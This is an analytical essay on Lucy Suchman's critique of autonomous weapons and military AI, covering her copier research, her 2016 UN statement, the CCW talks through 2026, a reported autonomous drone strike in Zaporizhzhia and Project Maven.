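# Lucy Suchman's talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

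## Suchman's earlier research and her first talks on remote warfare, to 2015

Lucy Suchman is an American anthropologist of technology, professor emerita at Lancaster University in England, and a long-standing critic of the military use of artificial intelligence. She objects to calling weapons "autonomous" because the word hides the people, categories and institutions that decide who becomes a target and who answers for it afterwards. She came to the subject from the study of office work. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as an intern in 1979, received her doctorate from Berkeley in 1984, and later ran a PARC research group on work practice before leaving for Lancaster in 2000. She also helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists worried about the military's reliance on computing,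 and sat on its board from 1982 to 1990, so her interest in war long predates the armed drone. She belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. ICRAC's profile, *Lucy Suchman*, links to her June 2012 essay on the "vagaries" of precision in targeted killing.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The drones that Suchman first wrote about fall outside the definition because crews flew them by remote control and people decided whether to fire. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapons. International humanitarian law, the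 law of armed conflict, governs their use and includes the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Its principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians. To apply that rule, soldiers need what the military calls situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening where they must act. Many who would restrict these weapons ask for meaningful human control, which means that people must be able to make informed, deliberate and accountable judgments about each use of force, rather than only approve a machine's output.

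### The photocopier study

Suchman became known for a study of people trying, often unsuccessfully, to make photocopies. Customers had complained that a large Xerox copier was too complicated, which baffled its designers. As Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading*, the company responded with an "expert help system" designed to identify the user's goal and supply a plan for reaching it. Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time, many of them in pairs because people who share a task tell each other what they think is going on.

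In *Plans and Situated Actions*, her doctoral thesis, published as a book in 1987, Suchman (1985) analysed the tapes by sorting each session into four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what it then displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it. Very little went into the column for detectable actions. The copier's sensors registered a cover opening or closing, a document in a tray, or a selection on the screen, but not the users' reading aloud, pointing, arguing or puzzled silence.

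Users answered questions about the job, and the program used their answers to choose a plan and turn it into instructions. After each change it could detect, it worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it reached a condition the machine did not yet meet, then displayed the instruction for that step. When one pair had to redo a job at a reduced size, the program skipped the steps they had already taken, so smoothly that they thought it was behaving just as before.

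The same method failed when the users' understanding of the job differed from the job defined in the program. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier needed a loose master copy first, so it delivered a single sheet. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The screen showed the next instruction because nothing was wrong by the program's criteria. The pair tried to fix a procedure that had no fault, which Suchman called a false alarm.

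Other users, told to close the document cover, closed the whole hinged unit that contained it. That returned the copier to an earlier state, and the screen again showed the instruction to open the unit. People at first took this for a new step and concluded that they had done the last one properly, since that is what a new turn from the other party usually means in conversation. Some repeated the cycle several times. In a worse error, which nobody noticed, a user put only the first page of a longer document into the feeder, where the designer expected all the pages. The sensor detected paper and the machine made four copies. "So it made four of the first?" she asked. Nothing contradicted her, so she loaded page two, while the program waited for her to remove the original.

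Suchman thought the designers had misunderstood what a plan is. They assumed that a plan is something in the head that produces action, so the plan and a few traces of behaviour should reveal what a person is doing. In her view, people use plans as one resource among others and work out what to do from their circumstances, which she called situated action. Her preface contrasts a European navigator, who charts a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk in Micronesia, who steers by wind, waves and stars and can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. She argued that all action is basically of the Trukese kind, even when people use charts. The tapes explain well why the program on this one copier misread these users, but they are too little evidence to show that every program must do the same.

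### Vera and Simon's objection

In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, defended the view that intelligence consists of processes that compare and change symbols, which they defined as patterns in memory that stand for things. On their account, a driver who follows a bend without thinking still has a stored rule to turn left if the road curves left. The driver is unaware of the rule, but they held that a process can use symbols without the person's awareness. They added that several robots that advocates of situated action admired were themselves symbolic systems.

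Suchman had written that people plan a canoe route down a set of rapids but, once in the water, "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and that stunt men put 99 per cent of the work into planning. By "plan" they meant a strategy for choosing each action in the light of current information, rather than a fixed sequence of movements, and a good plan included ways of recovering from mistakes.

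Suchman replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with her five-page *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), and she drew on that issue again for the opening chapter of *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the enlarged edition of her book. Her original discussion of the canoe was already milder than the position Vera and Simon attacked. In a sentence that Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, she wrote that the plan's purpose is "not to get your canoe through the rapids, but rather to orient you" so that you can rely on skill for the rest. Vera and Simon noted the concession in a footnote and judged her discussion contradictory. Clancey took a harder line than Suchman in *Situated Action* (1993), another reply in that issue, and called it a category error to suppose that the brain's structures resemble the symbols people write and read.

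If "plan" can mean a strategy that consults the situation at every step, much of Suchman's disagreement with Vera and Simon is about a word. The copier study bears on the rest. The copier's program checked the machine's state after each action and responded to what it found rather than following a fixed list, so it was a modest strategy in Vera and Simon's own sense. It failed because the machine's state left out nearly everything that showed a human observer what the users were doing. The study therefore doesn't rule out a symbolic program that copes, and Vera and Simon are right on that point. But even a flexible program is limited by its access to the situation, and Suchman later applied this part of her argument to weapons.

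### Configuration

By 2007 Suchman's question had shifted from what machines can understand to how people and machines come to have their abilities. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* treats the difference between humans and machines as something that people establish in practice, with political consequences. Suchman calls a particular arrangement of the two a "configuration", and on this view a capacity to act belongs to the arrangement. She explained the idea in a lecture at the University of Toronto on 12 December 2013, published in *The Scholar & Feminist Online* (Suchman 2016). Her example was a civil engineer called Andrea, who was designing a road interchange beside a new bridge over the Carquinez Strait in California. Andrea used what she had learned from walking around under the site and sitting through community meetings when she worked on the drawing on her screen. The drawing also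 let her do things that she could not have done by walking around the site.

In a less benign case from the lecture, the anthropologist Natasha Schüll studied casino machines. Their designers keep reducing the movement each bet requires, and the software adjusts to the player's tempo, until compulsive gamblers play to keep playing rather than to win. Rachel Prentice interviewed surgeons and found that some felt closer to the inside of the patient's body when operating through instruments than in open surgery. Suchman concluded from this that physical distance does not determine how involved a person is, a caution that also applies to drone crews.

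Suchman borrows from the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad the thesis that individuals do not exist before their relations but emerge from them. If the whole arrangement acts, it is hard to see whom to blame for what a weapon does. One can reply that how an ability arises and who must answer for its use are separate questions, and that investigators trace the arrangement to find the people who set it up. I think that reply works, but we can't tell from the theory alone where in the arrangement responsibility should lie. Suchman needs an answer for her work on killer robots, because she insists there on responsible human commanders.

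### Wishful mnemonics

Suchman and the roboticist Noel Sharkey called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013). They blamed some of the enthusiasm for it on vocabulary. The phrase "wishful mnemonics" comes from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, who had warned his colleagues against giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. Programmers choose such names for what they hope the code will do, and then readers, starting with the programmers themselves, take the names as descriptions of what it does. McDermott suggested calling the part G0034 instead, and then seeing whether it was still easy to argue that it understood anything.

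Their main exhibit is the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argued in research for the US Army that robots could be more humane in battle than soldiers. Arkin proposed to give a robot guilt, in the form of a single number, V_guilt, that rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation, for which it depends on human input. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

The robot stops firing when its guilt passes the threshold. Sharkey and Suchman compared this to a thermostat that cuts the heat at a certain temperature, and remarked that "weapons disabler" would name the same mechanism without the connotations. They are right about the name, but the mechanism could still be useful, and testing would be needed to show whether it would prevent unlawful killings.

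The legal half of the article concerns the principle of distinction, which requires a machine to tell civilians from combatants. The law offers no definition that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, then attacks if the signal matches no friendly one in its database. It cannot tell whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a school. Like the copier in Suchman's earlier research, it has few sensors and interprets whatever they register in a way fixed in advance.

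A second rule, proportionality, forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Sharkey and Suchman split it into an easy problem, choosing the munition that does the least damage around a given target, and a hard one, deciding whether to strike at all. They accepted that software might manage the easy problem. They also argued that a robot cannot be held accountable for what it does because it has no moral agency. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had dismissed this objection, arguing that trials after the fact are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. Sharkey and Suchman replied that deploying a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is still indefensible.

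Their remarks on what cameras and recognition software could do are dated, because computer vision has improved enormously since 2013, but better vision does not supply the missing definition of a civilian. They also did not fully answer Arkin's comparison. They granted that soldiers often fail in these judgments and sensibly recommended better training and closer monitoring, but they did not say how to judge a machine that demonstrably failed less often.

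### Toronto, December 2013

Suchman turned to war late in the Toronto lecture, beginning with a photograph from a November 2010 *New York Times* article on battlefield robots. It showed a remote-control console, with a caption about "helping to keep humans away from danger". Suchman pointed out that the people at the other end of the weapon are also human, and that the caption had silently left them out. The caption writer may have meant the operators, but using "humans" to mean only the people on one side is how the caption left out the others.

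She then turned to John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who had argued in April 2012 that remotely piloted aircraft distinguish terrorists from civilians more effectively than any earlier weapon. Suchman contrasted this claim with the testimony of Rafiq Rahman, a primary school teacher from Waziristan, Pakistan, who had told a congressional hearing how a drone strike killed his 67-year-old mother while she was picking okra. She also cited an estimate by Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism, that drones had killed at least 400 civilians in Pakistan since 2004 and another 200 people who were probably not combatants. Officials thought both figures were probably too low.

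The deaths undermine the inference from precise aim to correct identification, since a missile can hit exactly the person its crew chose and still kill a woman in a field. They do not refute Brennan's claim as he worded it, because he compared drones with other weapons, and a count of drone victims does not show how many people bombers or ground troops would have killed in the same places. Suchman took from the geographer Derek Gregory the idea that sharper pictures may not help much, because how people interpret a picture depends on which side they view it from.

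Her own fieldwork was on FlatWorld, a training simulator that the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California developed between 2001 and 2007. The US Army had put $45 million into the institute's first five years, and its director wanted to build something like the "holo-deck" of *Star Trek*. FlatWorld combined large projected screens with real doors, stage props from collaborators at Paramount Studios, and floor speakers that shook with the simulated explosions. Suchman met its lead designer, Jarrell Pair, in April 2012, and four months later he sent her three gigabytes of the project's files.

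One of them was a video tour from 2005. Before Pair opens the door, viewers hear calls to prayer and distant gunfire. Inside, a "bad guy" in a keffiyeh holds an automatic weapon until Pair, tapping on a tablet, replaces him with a "good guy", a clean-cut American infantryman. A small boy calls out to the visitors and then throws rocks at them. Pair explained that he was demonstrating the technology, not telling a story. Suchman was disconcerted that he could be so detached from what was on his screens.

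Her argument from the tour concerned situational awareness, which the military thinks of as recognizing threats that are already out there. Suchman argued that trainees first have to learn what a threat looks like, and that they learn it from figures somebody designed. She drew on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that the categories of sex persist because people keep re-enacting them, though never perfectly. Suchman proposed that "enemy" is a similar category, which repeated simulations help to make, so that training is "itself productive of the entities to be recognized". A man shooting at a patrol is a danger to it whatever the patrol learned in California, and she did not mean to deny that. Her argument applies where someone's status is unclear, as it often is for people who appear on a drone's video feed.

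The tour of this one simulator shows that FlatWorld's makers had built a particular picture of the enemy, recognisable by dress and by the sounds of a religion, into equipment meant for soldiers. Suchman did not report observing any trainees, describe how instructors used the scenes, or compare anyone's judgment before and after training, and she presented the analysis as a first attempt. An instructor might have used the boy with the rocks to teach restraint. A study would have to vary the figures between groups of trainees and then test the groups on ambiguous cases to show that such training changes whom soldiers take for an enemy.

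The best reason to expect an effect comes from Suchman's old opponents, Vera and Simon, who had praised flight simulators because they let pilots store responses to cues before they need them. If training works this way, whoever chooses the cues influences what the trainee will later react to. This makes Suchman's hypothesis plausible and gives researchers a way to test it, but it is not evidence that FlatWorld had the effect.

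In April 2014 Suchman and Jutta Weber spoke on "Human-Machine Autonomies" at a symposium on autonomous weapons in Florence. In the spring of 2015 she lectured on immersive simulation in Edinburgh and San Diego, and a year later she spoke about situational awareness to diplomats in Geneva.

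## The 2016 statement to the UN meeting on autonomous weapons

Suchman spoke to diplomats in Geneva on the morning of 12 April 2016, the second day of the CCW's third informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the five-day meeting. Ambassador Inchul Kim of South Korea chaired her session, where participants discussed autonomy and related concepts in the hope of reaching a working definition of the weapons. According to the programme from UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office, she shared the panel with Gro Nystuen, a specialist in humanitarian law from Oslo, Chris Jenks, who taught law in Dallas, and Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre.

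Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, summarised the session for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Nystuen said that states usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations. Jenks wanted states to focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and thought attempts to measure levels of autonomy unhelpful. Wallach thought states should be deciding how broad a ban to adopt, not whether to adopt one. Wareham recorded no reply that named Suchman, but Egypt's delegate came close to her view, saying that there was no empirical evidence of fully autonomous AI and that nobody was ever likely to achieve it. Britain's delegate thought it too soon to ban something that states could not define.

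### The argument

Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the briefing paper for her talk, gave the meeting an argument that runs in six steps:

1. Military rules, including the law of war, do not settle what a soldier should do. Someone has to interpret them in the situation at hand, which takes situational awareness.
2. The law relies on soldiers having this ability. It does not say in full what the ability consists of, and it could not.
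3. A machine can direct itself only if its designers specify, unambiguously and in advance, the conditions under which it should act.
4. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, as she and Sharkey had argued in 2013.
5. A machine therefore cannot reliably tell lawful human targets from unlawful ones, so lawful autonomous weapons are not feasible.
6. Weapons that cannot comply with the law violate it, and states should prohibit them.

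Her account of rules comes from her work on situated action. She wrote about the "strategic vagueness" of orders and plans, and thought general rules are useful because they leave competent people room to judge how to apply them.

Surrender illustrates her point. The law protects a fighter who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, so a designer might program a weapon to hold fire when a person raises both hands. But a man trying to surrender may have a broken arm or be holding up a wounded friend, and another man may raise his arms to throw a grenade. A soldier can consider whether the shooting has stopped, what the man is shouting and whether others have already come out unarmed. The designer can add conditions for these cases but can't add one for every possible case. An enemy who learns the conditions can also exploit them, and Suchman pointed out that opponents in combat work hard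 to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Soldiers also misjudge such cases, so the example shows only that the rule needs interpretation, not that people interpret it well.

Suchman contrasted combat with an assembly line, where engineers arrange the surroundings to suit the robot's sensors. An assembly line is a closed world, meaning that its relevant objects and events are specified in advance. For a similar reason, her argument excluded defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device that poses an imminent threat, such as an incoming missile. She was concerned with weapons that select people, or the buildings and vehicles they occupy, as targets.

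That exclusion is sensible, but it leaves open whether other settings are simple enough. Some opponents of a ban had imagined places where the presence of a human body would be enough to identify a lawful target. Suchman replied in a footnote that the boundaries of the combat zone are becoming less and less certain. This is a good answer for most wars, but it does not rule out a fortified strip of border with no civilians in it. Even there, the weapon would have to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

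She also stated her conclusion more strongly in the body of the paper than in the summary. In the summary, she wrote that the need for situational awareness "raises serious doubts" about whether autonomous weapons could operate lawfully. In the body, she called the problem at best unsolved and, in her view, unsolvable. Her evidence about how people follow rules supports the doubts, but the claim that no machine could ever succeed also depends on the premise that designers must specify everything in advance, which AI research has since undermined.

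### Parnas on software

To explain why a weapon might pass all its tests and still fail in battle, Suchman drew on the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote in 1985 about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. By her account, Parnas distinguished between correct and reliable software. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, which engineers can verify. It is reliable in use only if it can also assess whether the conditions that the specification assumes hold. The Xerox copier did what its program required but still failed its users. Similarly, a weapon that held fire at every pair of raised hands in a simulator would be correct, but if its designers had left the man with the broken arm out of the simulation, they would not learn how the weapon would respond to him.

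Engineers normally close the gap through repeated trials in conditions similar to those of intended use, or through experience with the system in service. Suchman held that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. She is convincing about a missile shield, which would first face realistic conditions in a nuclear war, but much less so about cheap drones that an army can launch every day. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an industry in which civilian engineers experiment quickly and production expands only after a design has worked on the battlefield. Trying out unproven weapons on people gives these engineers the experience that Suchman thought unavailable.

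### Speed and the definition of autonomy

Armed forces justify automation by the need to react faster, but each faster system leaves everyone less time to think. Suchman compared this to "launch on warning", the policy of firing nuclear missiles in response to a warning of attack. In February 2016, two UN special rapporteurs had recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Suchman added that such weapons could make human control impossible, because a person needs time to assess a situation before judging it. Pairing an operator with a machine helps only if the designers leave the operator that time.

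This point is one of the best in the paper, but it fits awkwardly with her answer to Biontino's question to the panellists. She told him that autonomy is not a matter of degree, and that a weapon becomes autonomous when its design no longer requires human control. Yet the time for judgment shrinks by degrees, from an hour to a few seconds. Her solution was to define control by whether someone can make a deliberative judgment about the lawfulness of a target. States would then have to agree on how much time and information such a judgment needs, and she proposed no minimum.

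Suchman said that her definition of autonomous weapons followed that of Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who defined them in the usual way, as weapons that need no further human intervention once activated. Her version adds that they operate in ways that "preclude deliberative and accountable human intervention". This addition creates a more serious problem, because if the lawful use of force requires accountable human judgment, any weapon that meets her definition is unlawful regardless of how well it recognises civilians.

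The argument about distinction concerns what a machine can recognise after activation, so it also holds under Heyns's wording, without the addition. But the addition affects what a ban would cover. Suppose a commander studies an area, satisfies herself that it contains only enemy tanks, and releases a weapon that chooses among them. The weapon is autonomous under Heyns's definition, but under Suchman's the commander's government could reply that it is not, because an accountable person had deliberated. The government could then keep the weapon while supporting the ban.

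Britain reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a machine that understood a commander's intentions, and said that existing highly automated weapons should be left out of the discussion. India's delegate complained, with some justification, that the definitions on offer were "self-serving" because they were meant to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons.

### Scharre's objection and the 2018 primer

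Shortly before Suchman's panel, the delegates heard from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Paul Scharre worked on autonomous weapons. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) makes an objection to her feasibility argument, that bans based on the present state of technology "make little sense" because the technology may improve. The sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. Like Suchman, CNAS held that people must have enough information and time to decide whether an attack is lawful. It suggested that states ask which decisions they would want to leave to people even if they had every technology they could imagine.

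Suchman's paper already contained a reply of sorts. She placed the burden of proof on those who favour the weapons, and remarked that predictions that technology "may evolve" are not statements of fact. That burden of proof is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy a weapon now. But she asked for a prohibition, and her argument supports a moratorium that would end once someone supplied the proof. To justify a permanent ban, she would have to show that the problem is unsolvable, or that machines should not make these decisions however well they make them.

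Two years later, Suchman (2018) returned to the dispute in *Unpriming the pump*, a blog post from the day before the CCW's delegates met again. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had written an introduction to AI for the delegates, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), which names no author but thanks Scharre in particular. Suchman complained that it began with AI's rapid advances when the delegates needed to hear about the technology's limits.

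The primer's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. UNIDIR concluded that AI could solve narrow problems given a clear goal, a sufficiently constrained environment and interactions that a computer could simulate. Suchman thought these conditions should have been a warning, since combat meets none of them. She also objected to the claim that more intelligent systems "could be granted more autonomy" and would succeed in more complex environments, which rests on the assumption that success at Go will carry over to war.

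Suchman was right about the conditions but somewhat unfair to the primer. Just after the passage she quoted, UNIDIR added that machines do not become more autonomous by themselves and that people choose to give them autonomy, a point she also makes. She also did not address the claim most relevant to her argument, that machines could now recognise images more reliably than people.

### What newer AI changes

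In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Suchman wrote that machine learning would not solve the problem because learning algorithms still relied on specified data formats rather than "open-ended horizons of input". General-purpose models in 2026 can answer questions about an ordinary photograph and a page of accompanying text, even if nobody anticipated the scene. An image file is still a specified format, but it restricts very little of what the picture may show.

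The lack of a definition of a civilian is therefore a smaller obstacle than Suchman supposed, because a program that learns from examples doesn't need one. UNIDIR described how image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that people had sorted into 20,000 categories. Nobody had to write a rule for recognising a cat. Soldiers also learn to recognise civilians without a definition precise enough to program.

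The lack of an agreed definition still makes it hard to check the results. Every game of Go ends with a result that shows whether the program won. Whether a man with a rifle belongs to a militia or is guarding his sheep depends on facts outside the picture, and the people who label training images may not know the answer. After a strike, often nobody finds out. Developers will therefore have trouble measuring errors in the cases where errors matter most. A better model can't recover what its sensors never recorded, which was also the copier's problem. But a human operator watching the same video has the same difficulty, so this is an argument against killing people at a distance on weak evidence, whether a person or a machine makes the choice.

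A convincing test would compare the models' mistakes with those of trained soldiers on the same footage of people whose status investigators had later established. The footage would include real and feigned surrenders and civilians carrying weapons. If the models did clearly better, Suchman's claim that lawful autonomy is infeasible would lose most of its support. Her argument about accountability would remain. She has since widened that argument in her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

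### The UN talks after 2016

The 2016 meeting recommended that states create a formal Group of Governmental Experts. CCW's *Final report* (2025) traces the group to a decision of the treaty's Fifth Review Conference that December, and Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) dates its first meeting to 13–17 November 2017. States decide by consensus under the CCW, so any one of them can block an agreement. Two participants reported in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that Russia's representative had already threatened to withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

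In 2019 the talks produced eleven guiding principles. These were still the only international agreement on autonomous weapons about three years later, when the international relations blog Duck of Minerva reviewed the talks. The Sixth Review Conference ended without progress in December 2021, after Japan, the United States and other countries blocked moves towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). The experts then worked on a draft they called the rolling text. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from it, Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported.

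ThePrint (2026) quoted the draft's central requirement as "context appropriate human judgment and control". The word "appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation, as it did in 2016, when the American delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to meaningful human control. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report contained elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the chair of a preparatory meeting said (United Nations, 2026), so it did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

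The Seventh Review Conference was to decide what to do with these elements. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of bargaining. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a weaker text, a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

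States accepted that version. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they would work on a possible accord until 2028 without committing to binding rules, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

In 2016 the delegates generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. Kramer (2026) wrote in *The New York Times* that it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people, and that Ukrainian officials said it carried an Nvidia chip. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) named the other two victims as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman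 Karpii, 48. It also quoted Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, who called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would pick out a target, probably a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) set out their evidence. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones that the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, and the code on one of these showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

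The missing antennas make remote control very unlikely, but a drone on a fixed course would not need antennas either. The claim that this drone chose its own target therefore depends on the code. The investigators work for one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

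If the account is right, the drone falls outside Suchman's definition, which covers people and the buildings or vehicles they occupy, but not a propane tank. Switzerland and Pakistan had both told the 2016 session that a definition should also cover force against objects. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia support that position, because they show that an attack on an object can kill people standing next to it.

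The strike is weak evidence about whether machines can tell civilians from combatants, because nobody appears to have given this one that task. The software looked for tanks, and whoever sent it to a petrol station in a city accepted the danger to anyone nearby. The strike illustrates Parnas's distinction, since a program could recognise propane tanks perfectly and the drone could still fly into a building on the way. It also supports Suchman's complaint that the word "autonomous" hides people's decisions. People chose the petrol station and the kind of target, and they sent out a drone that nobody could call back. A pilot with a video link could have turned away when Bubynets came into view, although nothing in the reporting shows that a Russian pilot would have.

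## Talks on Project Maven and target recognition, 2018 to 2021

In Geneva, Suchman had argued that the hard part of lawful killing is deciding who is a target. A year later, the Pentagon started Project Maven to automate part of that work, while leaving the decision to fire with people. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because software that only advises analysts is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Her argument about recognising combatants still applies to it. Maven became the main subject of her talks from 2018. She could also hope to influence the project, because Google was writing the software and some of its employees objected.

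### Project Maven and the campaign at Google

Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, or Project Maven, in April 2017. Suchman recounts in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that Work wanted to turn the Pentagon's enormous store of drone video into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". The first job was to label objects in the footage. Engineers would then use the labelled images to train software to detect and classify objects and alert analysts.

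Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, described its beginnings to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, first wanted to work with the AI laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain but made no progress with either. He settled for Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, and hoped it would supply both the recognition algorithms and a map display similar to Google Earth for use in war.

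Google worked on Project Maven through a staffing company in Virginia, and its involvement was not widely known until March 2018, when journalists reported an argument on an internal mailing list. The company said the software was for "non-offensive uses only". In May, Suchman and other academics publicly supported the protesting employees, saying that more automation would worsen a drone programme that was arguably already illegal. Linköping University's *Meaningful Human Control* calls her a leading figure in the campaign, though she gives most of the credit to the employees. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

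The employees' campaign got Google out of Maven, but the project continued. Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir for the display, and in 2025 Google dropped its objections to weapons work. Officials had said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix that targeting had been the intention and that the team was trying to put the software on drones even at the beginning. The project's director, General Jack Shanahan, had named that as a goal in 2017. The employees were therefore right to be suspicious, and Suchman had good reason to treat Maven as part of the same problem as autonomous weapons, because a program that points out targets to an analyst could later select them on board a drone.

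### Recognition without familiarity

Suchman discussed these matters at Linköping University in Sweden on 31 October 2018. The arms manufacturer Saab is in the same city, and the audience included people from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The hosts' short report lists her topics, including citizens' responsibility for how their countries fight, but does not explain her reasoning.

The following April she lectured on "Apparatuses of Recognition" at the University of Michigan on the 19th and in Toronto on the 22nd. Sandvig circulated the Michigan abstract in *Apparatuses of recognition* (2019), and the University of Toronto Faculty of Information published an advance notice of the Toronto lecture. She spoke at MIT on 7 November, and MIT STS Program's *Artificial Intelligence & Modern Warfare* (2019) gives a longer version of the same abstract. The MIT event also resulted in an 87-minute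 podcast, according to Metacast's *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2019). She joined the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg for an online panel on 10 February 2022, as part of the Vera List Center's *Remote Control* (2022).

The abstracts outline the argument, and the 2020 article supplies much of the detail. Maven's defenders said that more accurate recognition would spare noncombatants. Suchman asked what "relations of reciprocal familiarity" recognition presupposes, and what categories people use when they lack them. A villager recognises a neighbour's truck because she and the family know each other. An analyst watching the truck through a drone's camera has never met the people in it, can't hear them and can't be seen by them, so he has to rely on the categories he was given. Suchman took the word "apparatus" from Karen Barad, who uses it for an arrangement that draws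 the boundaries between the things it identifies. On this view, Maven helps to maintain the division into friends and enemies that is supposed to make the project necessary.

Her article cites a 2010 attack in the Uruzgan district of Afghanistan in which US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans. Derek Gregory's study of the attack describes a scattered network of air and ground forces trying to achieve "positive identification" of a threat to American troops. He argued that the video made its distant viewers feel close to those troops, while the other people on the screen remained strangers.

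A soldier can recognise an unfamiliar enemy by his uniform, because armies design uniforms so that strangers can recognise their soldiers. Suchman's argument applies where there are no uniforms. American intelligence officials proposed identifying enemies in those situations by their behaviour. In 2013 Letitia Long, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted "activity-based intelligence". She quoted a defence contractor's technologist, who said that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible".

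Suchman remarked on how convenient it was to treat changes between frames of video as signs of intent, since software can detect those changes. Movement can be good evidence of intent, as when a man buries something in a road at night. But somebody has to decide which movements count as suspicious, often without knowing how people there spend an ordinary day.

### The "ISIS pickup truck"

Maven's first training set contained 150,000 images, which people had labelled by hand using 38 categories. Suchman's best-known question about it concerns an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from a 2017 news report. In the 2020 article she asked about the truck and the 38 categories separately. In a talk in Munich in December 2024, published as Suchman (2025), *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, she counted the truck among the 38. The Pentagon had disclosed the number of categories but not the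 list, so the phrase may have been somebody's description rather than a label in the data. It is still a useful example because a system meant to find an armed group's vehicles needs a similar category.

A drone's camera can record a pale pickup, its route, and perhaps men in the back or a gun bolted to the bed. Labelling the truck "ISIS" adds a claim about who controls it. A farmer may have owned the same truck a week earlier, and other armed groups, including some American allies, drove similar ones. The person labelling the image has to get the affiliation from intelligence reports, the drone's location, or an idea of what ISIS trucks usually look like.

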